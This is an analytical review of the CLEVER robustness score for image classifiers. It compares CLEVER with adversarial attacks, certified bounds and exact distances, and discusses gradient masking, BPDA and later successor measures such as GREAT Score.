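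The ℓ∞ results for distillation on MNIST are less favourable to the score. Both attacks needed smaller ℓ∞ changes on the distilled network than on the undefended one, for every kind of target, while CLEVER's ℓ∞ score rose each time. I-FGSM ran for ten times as many iterations on the distilled network, which could account for the drop in its distortions. CW ran for the same number on both, and its distortions still fell by 3% to 10%.

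CLEVER and the attacks disagree most clearly about the Bounded ReLU defence on MNIST. For the least likely target, the defence raises the CLEVER score from 1.257 to 3.312, while CW's distortion barely changes, from 2.377 to 2.349. In ℓ∞, the score rises from 0.090 to 0.257 while I-FGSM's distortion falls from 0.313 to 0.276. On CIFAR-10, the defended network is less robust according to both CLEVER and the attacks, and Weng and colleagues conclude that the defence doesn't work there.

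CLEVER's value of 3.312 for the defended network is too high, since the attack achieved an average distance well below it. Bounded ReLU may still have moved the class boundary somewhat farther away, even though the attack found no change in distance, because the attack might have overshot more on the undefended network. The defended network also had the poorest Weibull fits and was the only one whose score depended noticeably on the number of batches. A likely reason is that a capped unit has no gradient once it reaches its cap, which is a form of gradient masking.

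### Certified radii from Fast-Lin and CROWN

Certified radii can check the scores from below. A few months after CLEVER, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presented two certification methods. Fast-Lip bounds the Lipschitz constant, while Fast-Lin bounds the margin directly, without using a Lipschitz constant. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on CLEVER.

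Like Fast-Lip, Fast-Lin starts from a range for the input y of each ReLU unit over the ball, here written as l to u. If l is negative and u positive, the unit could be active or inactive, and Fast-Lin encloses it between two parallel lines:

(u/(u − l)) · y ≤ max(0, y) ≤ (u/(u − l)) · (y − l)

The method replaces each uncertain unit with one of these lines, chosen by the sign of the weight that follows it. The result is a linear function that is never above the margin, and its smallest value on a ball has a simple formula. If that value is positive, the ball contains no adversarial example. A binary search finds the largest ball for which the value is positive.

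The one-dimensional margin from the first section, 3 − t + 5·max(0, −t), has a true distance of 3 but a Lipschitz radius of only 0.5. On a ball of radius ε around t = 0, the unit's input ranges from −ε to ε, so both lines have slope ½. Replacing the unit with its lower line gives the lower bound 3 − t − 2.5t = 3 − 3.5t, which stays positive up to about ε = 0.86, a larger radius than the Lipschitz one but still far below 3.

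*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. In the example, a slope of 0 gives the exact answer of 3 and a slope of 1 gives only 0.5. CROWN chooses the slope that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU, which is 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and 0 otherwise. In the example u equals |l|, so this rule picks 1, the worse slope, but it usually helps on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues report certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's on two large networks. CROWN also handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan units. Its five authors had all worked on CLEVER.

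Both papers use fully connected networks and the same 100 test images, so the table shows their results together. It gives average ℓ2 distances for random target classes, and each hidden layer has 1,024 or 2,048 units. Layer counts include the output layer, and "layer product" means the certified radius based on the product of layer norms.

| Network | Layer product | Fast-Lin | CROWN | CLEVER | CW |
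|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.402 | 0.633 | – | 1.284 | 1.878 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.102 | 0.439 | – | 1.244 | 2.039 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 1.423 | 1.892 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.0033 | 0.077 | – | 0.640 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.0108 | 0.041 | – | 0.586 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.0003 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.515 | 0.973 |

CLEVER lies between the certificate and the attack on every network, as an accurate estimate would, but many inaccurate estimates would too. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average true distance could be anywhere from 0.075 to 0.973, a thirteenfold range. The score is nearly seven times the CROWN radius, too far above it for the certificate to confirm. The certificates also become looser with depth. CLEVER is about twice Fast-Lin's radius on the two-layer network and 14 times on the six-layer one, while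 CW's distortion doesn't indicate that the deeper MNIST networks are much more fragile.

CLEVER's averages were more reliable lower bounds in the Fast-Lin paper than in the first paper. Weng and colleagues list 78 averages, covering three norms, targeted and untargeted scores, and both large and very small networks, and every one is below the attack's average. None of these networks used bounded ReLU, and three of the five earlier violations came from networks that did.

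The other two violations now look doubtful. The two-layer MNIST network is much like the earlier single-hidden-layer one, but with ReLU units instead of softplus, and CW needed similar ℓ2 changes on both. Its scores rose with the difficulty of the target, from 0.810 for the runner-up class to 1.284 for a random class and 1.672 for the least likely one, whereas the earlier scores were nearly equal, at 1.383, 1.432 and 1.409. A mix-up of target classes in the first experiment would explain this. It would also explain why the earlier untargeted score, which doesn't depend on how the classes are labelled, was 0.819, close to the new runner-up score. The published averages can't confirm a mix-up, and the change of activation function may also have affected the scores.

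The rankings of these networks add little support for Zhang and colleagues' description of CLEVER as able to reflect the level of robustness of different networks. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the seven-layer network is the most robust of the three according to CW but the least robust according to CLEVER. Across both datasets and all three kinds of target, the ℓ2 rank correlation between CLEVER and CW is never above 0.5, and it is −1 for the least likely target on MNIST. However, CW's averages for those three MNIST networks differ by only 2%, so there was hardly any difference to rank. The comparison is fairer on CIFAR-10, where CW needed distinctly smaller changes for the six-layer network than for the other two. CLEVER agreed that this network was the least robust for the runner-up class, but ranked it second for the other targets.

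Certificates can sometimes show whether a defence worked, which neither an attack nor CLEVER can do alone. If the certified radius of the defended network is larger than the distortion an attack used to fool the undefended one, the defence must have increased the true distance. In the Fast-Lin paper, Weng and colleagues applied adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, to the three-layer MNIST network. The average ℓ∞ radius that Fast-Lin certified for random targets rose from 0.022 to 0.173, which is larger than the average distortion of 0.148 that CW found on the undefended network. Provided the images in the two tests are comparable, adversarial training made that network more robust. Defensive distillation raised the certified radius to 0.038, which is too small to show whether the true distance increased.

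### Exact distances on very small networks

For the strictest test, Weng and colleagues used Reluplex, a solver published by Katz and colleagues in 2017. It determines whether a ball contains an adversarial example by working through the possible combinations of active and inactive ReLU units. Repeating this for different radii gives the minimum adversarial perturbation. Weng and colleagues could run it only in the ℓ∞ norm and only on two tiny MNIST networks, one with a single hidden layer of 20 units and the other with two.

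Even there, Reluplex was slow. On the smaller network, it took between 38 seconds and six minutes per image on average, depending on the target class. On the larger one, it took between 4.7 and 12.6 hours. Fast-Lin needed less than seven milliseconds. The difficulty of exact search is partly inherent, though better engineering might speed it up. The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the minimum ℓ1 perturbation, where n is the number of units.

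The table gives the average ℓ∞ distances over 100 images:

| Hidden layers and target | Fast-Lin | CLEVER | Exact | CW | CLEVER ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, runner-up | 0.0191 | 0.0235 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 | 0.57 |
| One, random | 0.0309 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 0.55 |
| One, least likely | 0.0448 | 0.0662 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 | 0.57 |
| Two, runner-up | 0.0158 | 0.0223 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 | 0.53 |
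| Two, random | 0.0229 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 0.56 |
| Two, least likely | 0.0304 | 0.0566 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 | 0.54 |

CLEVER's scores for these networks were only a little over half the exact minimum distortion, although Weng and colleagues describe them as close to it. Fast-Lin was further off, with a radius between 29% and 46% of the exact value. The CW attack gave a much better estimate, with distortions between 4% and 19% too large.

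These results also test CLEVER's use as a checkpoint. CW's average distortion was about twice the average CLEVER score, but the exact distances show that no attack could have reduced CW's average by more than about 16%. Most of the gap came from the score being too low, so the gap would have been a poor reason to look for a much stronger attack. Weak attacks may explain more of the ℓ∞ gaps in the original paper, because the attacks there seem to have been weaker. I-FGSM needed an average distortion of 0.173 to reach a random class on the earlier MNIST network with one hidden layer, while CW needed 0.129 on the similar two-layer network in the later paper.

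The ratio of score to exact distance stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 in all six rows, so multiplying the score by 1.8 would have given a good estimate of the average distance on these two networks. But the two networks have the same kind of architecture and training data, and the ratio of score to the distance found by the CW attack varied much more across the networks in the original paper.

The low scores are compatible with Jordan and Dimakis's finding that CLEVER underestimated the Lipschitz constant by 37% on small MNIST networks. Underestimating the constant raises the score, but the Lipschitz radius is itself well below the true distance, so the two errors partly cancel. If the same 37% error applied to these networks, the correct Lipschitz radius would be only about 35% of the true distance, and the error in the constant would raise the score to 55%. This calculation is only illustrative,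 because the 37% error was measured on other networks. But if it is roughly right, a better estimate of the constant would have moved these scores further from the true distance, while making them safer as lower bounds.

The exact distances also show that two similar networks are hard to rank. For the runner-up class, the network with two hidden layers is 2% more robust than the other, but CLEVER ranks it as less robust. For a random class, it is 12% less robust. CLEVER ranks the networks correctly in this case, while CW rates the one with two hidden layers as slightly more robust, despite having much smaller errors than CLEVER.

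## Does gradient masking mislead CLEVER as it misleads attacks?

CLEVER relies on the same gradients that most white-box attacks follow, although it isn't an attack itself. Gradient masking makes those gradients useless to an attack without making the network robust. Goodfellow argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (April 2018) that masking would also make CLEVER's scores too high. Weng and colleagues replied that October that a technique from the attack literature removes the problem. The technique works only on masking that the user already knows about.

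### How a network loses its useful gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes of gradient masking in defended networks. A defence may include an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or one whose derivative is numerically inaccurate. It may transform the input at random, so that each gradient reflects a single random draw. Or it may pass the input through so many computation steps that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

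Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. The defences' creators claimed robustness to white-box attacks but offered no certificate. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed to work around the masking broke six of these completely and one partially. The creators had mistaken the failure of gradient-based attacks for robustness.

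### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow's counterexample starts with a fragile network g and puts a staircase function in front of it. The function rounds every pixel up to the next multiple of 1/255:

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255

The pixel values of an 8-bit image are already multiples of 1/255, so the staircase h leaves the image unchanged and the combined network g(h(x)) classifies it as g does. The combined network therefore also misclassifies any adversarial example for g saved as an 8-bit image.

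But h is flat between its jumps, so the gradient of the combined network is zero everywhere except at the jumps. A random point has no chance of landing on a jump, because the jumps take up none of the ball's volume. All 512,000 gradient norms in a CLEVER run would therefore be zero. With L estimated as zero, g(x0)/L is infinite and the score equals the sampling radius R. In the original experiments R was 5, nearly twice the largest average ℓ2 distortion that the CW attack needed on any network.

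There is an objection to this example, which Goodfellow raises himself. A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. He therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. Let s be the share of each step that the ramp takes up. For a network with a single input, a random point misses the ramps with probability 1 − s, and N independent points all miss them with probability

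(1 − s)^N

For any fixed N, this probability approaches 1 as the ramps become narrower. Missing the ramps is less likely with an image, because the gradient is zero only if every pixel is on a flat part. If the pixels behave independently, the exponent for an image with d pixels is dN.

| Ramp share s | One input, 1,024 points | One input, 512,000 points | 784 inputs, 512,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
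| 1/5 | 10^−99 | under 10^−1,000 | under 10^−1,000 |
| 10^−3 | 0.36 | under 10^−222 | under 10^−1,000 |
| 10^−6 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 10^−174 |
| 10^−9 | almost 1 | 0.9995 | 0.67 |

Goodfellow illustrates the idea with ramps five times narrower than a step, but ramps that wide wouldn't raise a CLEVER score. A ramp that takes up a share s of a step's width has to climb the whole step, so its slope is 1/s. With s = 1/5, a random point near an MNIST image has about 157 pixels on ramps, each contributing five times its usual slope. The gradient's ℓ2 norm is then typically about √5 times what it would be without the staircase, so the score falls by more than half. Narrower ramps bring the score closer to zero, until they are so narrow that no sample lands on one and the score rises to R.

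For MNIST, that requires s to be around 10^−9. Each ramp would then be about 4 × 10^−12 wide, while neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart. Most of the ramps would fall between the numbers the computer can represent, so the function would behave like the original staircase. The version with ramps is mathematically sound, but in practice the danger comes from discontinuous functions.

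### Finite precision and silent failure

Goodfellow also argues that every function on a digital computer is a step function. Because values are rounded to a finite number of bits, an output can change only in jumps, so only a constant function satisfies CLEVER's conditions.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because backpropagation doesn't differentiate the rounded function. For x², it computes 2x, the derivative of the function the programmer intended, and rounding affects only the last digits. Weng and colleagues make the same point, and say the objection would apply to someone who estimated gradients by comparing the outputs for two nearby inputs, as some black-box attacks do.

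Goodfellow's example of saturated units is more serious, because here rounding can reduce the computed gradient to zero. The derivative of a sigmoid unit is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where σ(u) is the unit's output. At u = 20, the output rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed derivative is 0. A unit with large weights is saturated almost everywhere and has a steep slope only in a narrow band, like a single step of the staircase. Goodfellow notes that Brendel and Bethge had already observed in 2017 that saturated sigmoid units can interfere with attacks.

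He also objects that CLEVER returns a score without warning when the gradients are uninformative, so a high score doesn't distinguish robustness from masking. A user who inspected the sampled gradient norms would notice if they were all zero, but partial masking can leave norms that look normal. Partial masking may be why the scores for the MNIST network with bounded ReLU were too high.

### The reply

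Weng and colleagues first point out that CLEVER uses logits. A later study shows how much this can matter. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. For one image the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, and the softmax rounded the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the usual training loss is computed from the difference between these probabilities and the correct label. That difference was zero, so the gradient was zero in every layer.

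Attacks that used this loss failed badly. On a 20-layer network trained on clearly marked and clearly blank bubbles, the attack left robust accuracy at 100% even when it could change every pixel by the full range from black to white. The same attack reduced it to 0% with a loss computed from logits. CLEVER also uses logits, so it would avoid this problem. Mahmood and colleagues' networks had no defence, so the example also supports Goodfellow's point that masking can arise unintentionally.

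The reply also defends CLEVER on the grounds that it samples many points. Some defences distort the gradient only very close to each image, and attackers can get out of that region by first adding a little random noise. CLEVER's random points probably lie outside it too. But sampling many points doesn't help with a staircase, which is flat around every point in the ball.

For staircases, Weng and colleagues point out that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who can see how the network processes its input. A designer who knows about the staircase can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique that Athalye and colleagues developed for their attacks. BPDA runs the network normally in the forward direction. In the backward direction, it replaces the layer that has no useful derivative with a similar function that has one. Since h(x) is close to x, the simplest replacement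 is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

∇g(h(x)) ≈ ∇g evaluated at the point h(x)

CLEVER can then sample a point, round it, compute the original network's gradient at the rounded point, and use the norm of that gradient as before.

### The DenseNet test

Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75. They used 100 validation images and 200 batches of 1,024 points. The table gives the average ℓ2 CLEVER scores, computed with BPDA for the transformed networks. The last column is the average distortion that the CW attack found on the same images, apparently using the untransformed network.

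| Target class | No transformation | Bit-depth reduction | JPEG compression | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

All six scores for the transformed networks were 19% to 28% lower than the originals. Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations don't make the network more robust, and that BPDA resolves Goodfellow's concern.

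BPDA stops the score from jumping to R. However, the test doesn't measure how large the masking problem was, because there are no scores for the transformed networks without BPDA. The test is also weak evidence about the transformations. BPDA leaves the transformation out of the backward pass, so the score reflects how steep the original network is at transformed images. The scores would probably be similar even if a transformation had made the network more robust.

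A one-pixel example shows how far the score can be from the true distance. Suppose the original margin is g(x) = 1 − 4x, which reaches zero at x = 0.25. A layer in front of it rounds x to 0 if it is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise, so the prediction now changes at x = 0.5. BPDA gives a slope of size 4 everywhere. For an image at x = 0, the margin is 1 and the score is 1/4 = 0.25, half the true distance of 0.5. An image at x = 0.49 also rounds to 0, so its score is 0.25 as well, which is 25 times its true distance of 0.01. Both scores are wrong even though the slope is exactly right for g.

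Bit-depth reduction creates the same kind of edge in real photographs. Keeping only the top three bits leaves a pixel value of 64 unchanged but turns 63 into 32. Lowering a pixel by one level at such an edge changes the photograph by 1/255 and the network's input by 32/255. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 4,100 of a photograph's 150,528 intensities lie on an edge. Lowering half of them by one level would change the photograph by about 0.18 in ℓ2 and the network's input by about 5.7.

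An attacker could use only those pixels, and only by lowering them, so this doesn't prove that a change of 0.18 would fool the network. Still, the average score for random targets was 0.262, and the CW attack needed a change of only 0.528 without the transformation. An attack designed to exploit the edges might well succeed with a change smaller than the score, but Weng and colleagues don't report such an attack.

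*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists the estimation of Lipschitz constants by extreme value theory among methods with statistical guarantees, and defines such a guarantee as a quantitative limit on the error of a claim. But CLEVER's output includes no such limit, with or without BPDA, so a user can't say how likely it is that the true distance is below the score.

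### Masking that nobody has noticed

To use BPDA, someone must identify the layer that masks the gradients and choose a replacement for it. This is easy when the layer is a rounding function that the designer added on purpose, but much harder when the masking comes from training or numerical error. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Li and colleagues found gradient masking under some settings even in networks trained with TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training.

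Evaluators usually look for masking in the behaviour of attacks. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes doesn't always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make an attack more successful.

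The ballot networks showed two of these signs. On a version of the 20-layer network trained on data that included ambiguous marks, raising the attack's budget from 4/255 to 32/255 increased the measured robust accuracy from 17% to 65%, and the attack still failed on 64% of images when its budget had no effective limit. In *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, the main sign of masking is still that adversarial examples made on another network work better than a white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not reveal every case.

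Other checks use the gradients directly. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence, measures the size of the gradient and compares the slope that backpropagation gives in a random direction with the change in the loss over a small step in that direction. A staircase function would fail this comparison, because backpropagation gives a slope of zero but a step that crosses a jump changes the loss. A CLEVER user could run both checks at the sampled points, though neither is part of CLEVER.

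A third approach is to test the attack on a problem with a known answer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that retrains a network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to evaluate the defence. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed only 60% of the time. The same construction could test CLEVER, since any score larger than the distance to the known adversarial example would be wrong.

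That defence combines predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8%. Zhang and colleagues then attacked a version with a simpler way of combining the predictions, averaged gradients over many random draws, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. With further tuning, this reduced the robust accuracy to about 11%, which showed that AutoAttack had overstated it by about 50 percentage points.

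### A failed attack and a wrong score

Masking thus misleads attacks as badly as it misleads CLEVER, and it can mislead both on the same network. But as Athalye and colleagues put it, an attacker needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to show that none can. A successful attack produces an altered image that can be checked without gradients. Masking may have made the change larger than necessary, but the adversarial example still works. CLEVER produces only a score, which can't locate an adversarial example if it is low or rule one out if it is high.

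The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation contained a serious bug. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could grow with every stage. It reached ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the error. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and used a separate script to check them against the original images and the original defence.

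A CLEVER script could contain a bug of the same size. If the bug made every gradient norm ten times too small, scores below the cap could be up to ten times too high. A second script could not catch the error by checking altered images, because CLEVER doesn't produce any.

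## What have later comparisons of CLEVER with attacks found?

The researchers who created CLEVER made the 2018 comparisons. Other groups have since compared it with attacks on more images and more kinds of network, usually while proposing a measure of their own. Their results suggest that CLEVER is better at sorting one network's images by how easy they are to attack than at ranking different networks. But the evidence is limited, because one of the papers uses the name CLEVER for a different quantity and two others mainly test successors to the score.

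### A hundred networks

The largest of these studies uses CLEVER to measure robustness and tests CLEVER itself only indirectly. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether networks are more robust if their test images activate more of their units. They trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, from small LeNets to a 101-layer ResNet, and attacked each with FGSM, CW and JSMA, which makes large changes to a few influential pixels. They then retrained every network three times, each time adding one attack's adversarial examples to the training data.

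They computed CLEVER scores in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms for all 100 networks, along with a global Lipschitz constant that is essentially the product of the layers' ℓ∞ constants. CLEVER took 12 GPU-hours for one of the GoogLeNets, so they used only 50 images and 50 batches for that family. They compared measures with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4, the lowest value they count as moderate, means the two measures put 70% of pairs in the same order.

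Dong and colleagues compared the adversarial examples found on each original network with the change in that network's CLEVER score after retraining. On CIFAR-10, they found no correlation between that change and any property of the attacks. On MNIST, the score rose less when the examples had a larger average ℓ2 distortion, and more when they closely resembled the original images. The correlations for the GoogLeNets often had the opposite sign to those for the other network families.

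Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that CLEVER measures the distance to misclassification, because the attacks were run on each network before retraining, while the change in score measures the effect of retraining. The distortions also depend heavily on the attack's settings. FGSM used the same steps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for every MNIST network. JSMA succeeded on only 25% of images for the VGG networks, so its average distortion covers only those images, which were probably easier to attack than the rest.

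On CIFAR-10, the change in CLEVER correlated moderately with two measures of how well retraining had preserved the network's ordinary performance. Dong and colleagues suggest that such measures could be used to estimate, with little computation, whether a defence works. That is true only if a higher CLEVER score means greater robustness, which their study assumes.

### Sorting the images of one network

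Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested CLEVER more directly in *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They computed CLEVER scores for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and checked whether the photographs with low scores were the ones that attacks succeeded on. They used three networks without defences, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16 (a 16-layer convolutional network).

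They were promoting a rival measure, the Adversarial Converging Time Score (ACTS), which divides the margin between two classes by the rate at which it shrinks as the image moves in an attack's direction. Suppose the margin is 4, the steepest slope anywhere in the ball is 16, and the margin shrinks at a rate of 5 in the attack's direction. CLEVER with the exact constant gives 4/16 = 0.25, while ACTS gives 4/5 = 0.8. ACTS estimates how far that particular attack will have to move the image and is not meant as a lower bound.

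The attacks were FGSM, I-FGSM (which the paper calls BIM) and PGD, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 times 1/255. Rounding the altered photograph to 8 bits would remove changes this small. PGD ran for only three steps but still changed the prediction for 22% to 69% of the photographs that the networks had classified correctly.

Wang and colleagues say they followed the original CLEVER settings, but they probably used far fewer batches. Their computation took 196 seconds per image for ResNet-50 and 331 seconds for Inception-v3 on a V100 graphics card. The original timings imply 42 and 74 minutes, respectively, for 500 batches and one target class on an older card.

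For each network and attack, they drew one histogram of the scores of images on which the attack succeeded and another for images on which it failed. Their statistic is the area where the histograms overlap, divided by the total number of images. This is the error rate of guessing the more common outcome in each image's histogram bin, knowing only the bin.

Whether an overlap of 12% is good depends on how often the attack succeeds. If the score carried no information, the best guess would always be the more common outcome, and the error rate would equal the share of the rarer one. The table compares the published overlaps for PGD with this baseline, which is calculated from the networks' accuracies on the full validation set.

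| Network | PGD budget | Uninformative score | CLEVER, ℓ2 | ACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.1/255 | 22% | 12.0% | 0.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.3/255 | 47% | 11.9% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1/255 | 26% | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3/255 | 35% | 14.8% | 6.1% |
| VGG16 | 0.1/255 | 28% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| VGG16 | 0.3/255 | 31% | 13.8% | 4.6% |

CLEVER makes 45% to 75% fewer errors than an uninformative score would. It does worse with FGSM at the smallest budget, where it makes only about 30% fewer errors for Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. The ℓ∞ scores usually overlap slightly less than the ℓ2 scores, which makes sense because the attacks are limited in ℓ∞. So a low CLEVER score indicates that an image is more vulnerable to attack, at least on these three networks.

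It is unclear how much of this is due to the Lipschitz estimate. An image whose two leading classes are nearly tied is easy to attack almost regardless of the slope, so the margin alone might sort the images fairly well. Measuring the overlap for the margin alone would answer this, but the comparison covers only CLEVER and ACTS.

ACTS did better than CLEVER in every combination of network, attack and budget, and took about a tenth of a second per image. But it had a large advantage, because it uses the direction of the attack whose success it predicts. At the small budgets tested, the margin changes almost linearly, so dividing the margin by its slope in that direction is close to running the attack.

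The accuracies for I-FGSM with a budget of 0.2/255 are identical to those for FGSM with a budget of 0.3/255, to two decimal places, on all three networks. This could be a copying error. The same match would also appear if I-FGSM took its three steps, each half the budget, in the same direction with no limit on the total change, which would then be 1.5 times the stated budget. The PGD results don't have this problem.

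The other odd result is that, for a few images (at most ten in any comparison), the same attack succeeded with a smaller budget but failed with a larger one. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that lower bounds may not always make sense. A simpler explanation is that the attack missed an adversarial example when given the larger budget. The earlier example was still available, because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

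### Ranking the same three networks

The same paper's evidence on ranking networks is much less favourable to CLEVER. The table shows each network's average CLEVER score and, calculated from the published accuracies, the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after the attacks.

| Network | Average CLEVER score | Survived FGSM, 0.3/255 | Survived PGD, 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
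| VGG16 | 0.370 | 39% | 31% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.215 | 56% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.126 | 46% | 35% |

CLEVER ranks VGG16 first by a wide margin, but VGG16 has the lowest accuracy under every attack at every budget. The rank correlation is −0.5. The average ACTS scores also rank VGG16 first, and Wang and colleagues conclude from this that VGG16 is the most robust of the three. But the agreement could just as well come from a shared fault, since both scores divide a gap between classes by a slope.

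Three networks are too few to show that CLEVER fails in general. Both rankings could also be right, because average distance and accuracy at a fixed budget can rank networks differently.

### Average distance against accuracy at a fixed size

Take networks A and B from the first section. Every image is at distance 1 on network A, while half are at 0.2 and half at 3 on network B. Which network looks more robust depends on the budget:

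| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 1 | 1.6 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 0% | 50% |

The average distance is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. For A that area is 1 × 1 = 1. For B it is 1 × 0.2 for ε up to 0.2, plus 0.5 × 2.8 for ε from 0.2 to 3, which comes to 1.6. The average therefore combines all values of ε, whereas a leaderboard reports robust accuracy at a single value. The CLEVER figure comparable to robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is the fraction of images that score above 0.5, not the average score.

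VGG16 could resemble network B, with many fragile images and some very robust ones. Wang and colleagues used attack budgets so small that their attacks could succeed only on the fragile images. But the published averages don't show how the scores are distributed, so CLEVER may instead have ranked the networks wrongly.

### GREAT Score and AutoAttack

A set of 17 defended CIFAR-10 networks shows how large this effect is in practice. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, tested a successor to CLEVER on all the networks in RobustBench's ℓ2 category that AutoAttack doesn't defeat completely. Chen had also helped to create CLEVER. Their score needs no gradients, which makes it usable on a commercial service that reveals only its predictions. A generative model produces artificial images of a known class, and the score for each image is

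√(π/2) × max(p_c − p_j, 0)

where p_c is the network's output for the correct class, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p_j is the largest output for any other class. GREAT Score is the average over the images, usually 500 of them.

The average is not a lower bound on the average ℓ2 distance to misclassification for every classifier, although Li and colleagues present it as a certified one. For example, a network could take a single pixel as input and output 1 for class A when the pixel value is above 0.5, and 1 for class B when it is below. If the generated images of class A all have a pixel value of 0.6, the score is √(π/2), or about 1.25, while the true distance is 0.1. Replacing the jump with a very steep ramp would give the same result. The constant in the formula is correct for a function averaged over Gaussian noise, whose slope can't exceed √(2/π), but the score uses the network's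 outputs without this averaging.

In the experiments, the average CLEVER score was below the CW attack's average distortion for all 17 networks. The choice of networks made that likely. A score above the attack's distortion would be most expected from an undefended network that is confident and fragile, but the experiments included only networks with some robust accuracy at ε = 0.5.

The rankings are more informative. Li and colleagues had two sets of AutoAttack results at ε = 0.5, one from RobustBench's ordinary test images and one from 500 generated images. They also ran the CW attack on the generated images. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation with each set of AutoAttack results. The CW row is calculated from their published averages.

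| Measure | AutoAttack, test images | AutoAttack, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| GREAT Score, calibrated | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Average CW distortion | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| AutoAttack, generated images | 0.73 | – |

The CW row compares average distance with accuracy at a fixed size. Even on the same 500 images, the correlation is 0.85 rather than 1, and some of that gap may come from CW overshooting. For example, the network listed as Rebuffi_extra had a higher average distortion than the one listed as Sehwag (1.859 against 1.392), but it kept fewer of the generated images correct under AutoAttack (87.2% against 89.2%). On the test images, Rebuffi_extra was ahead by five points, so the order at ε = 0.5 also depends on which images are used.

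Changing only the perturbation budget ε can also alter a ranking. Using 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between AutoAttack's rankings at ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.7. On ImageNet, they compared network rankings from random samples of 10,000 images with the ranking from all 50,000, and the correlation averaged 0.907 over 100 trials. CLEVER, like any other measure, therefore can't be expected to agree perfectly with attacks in a study of a few hundred images and a handful of networks.

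The 0.90 for the calibrated score needs some caution. Li and colleagues calibrated it by running the CW attack on every generated image and then searching for the temperature (a number that rescales the network's outputs) that made the score's ranking agree best with CW's. The calibrated score therefore loses the advantage of needing no attack. Strangely, it also agrees better with AutoAttack on the test images than on the generated images from which it was computed. The high figure may partly reflect traits that better-trained networks share, such as a certain pattern of confidence. Those traits may not carry over to networks trained in other ways.

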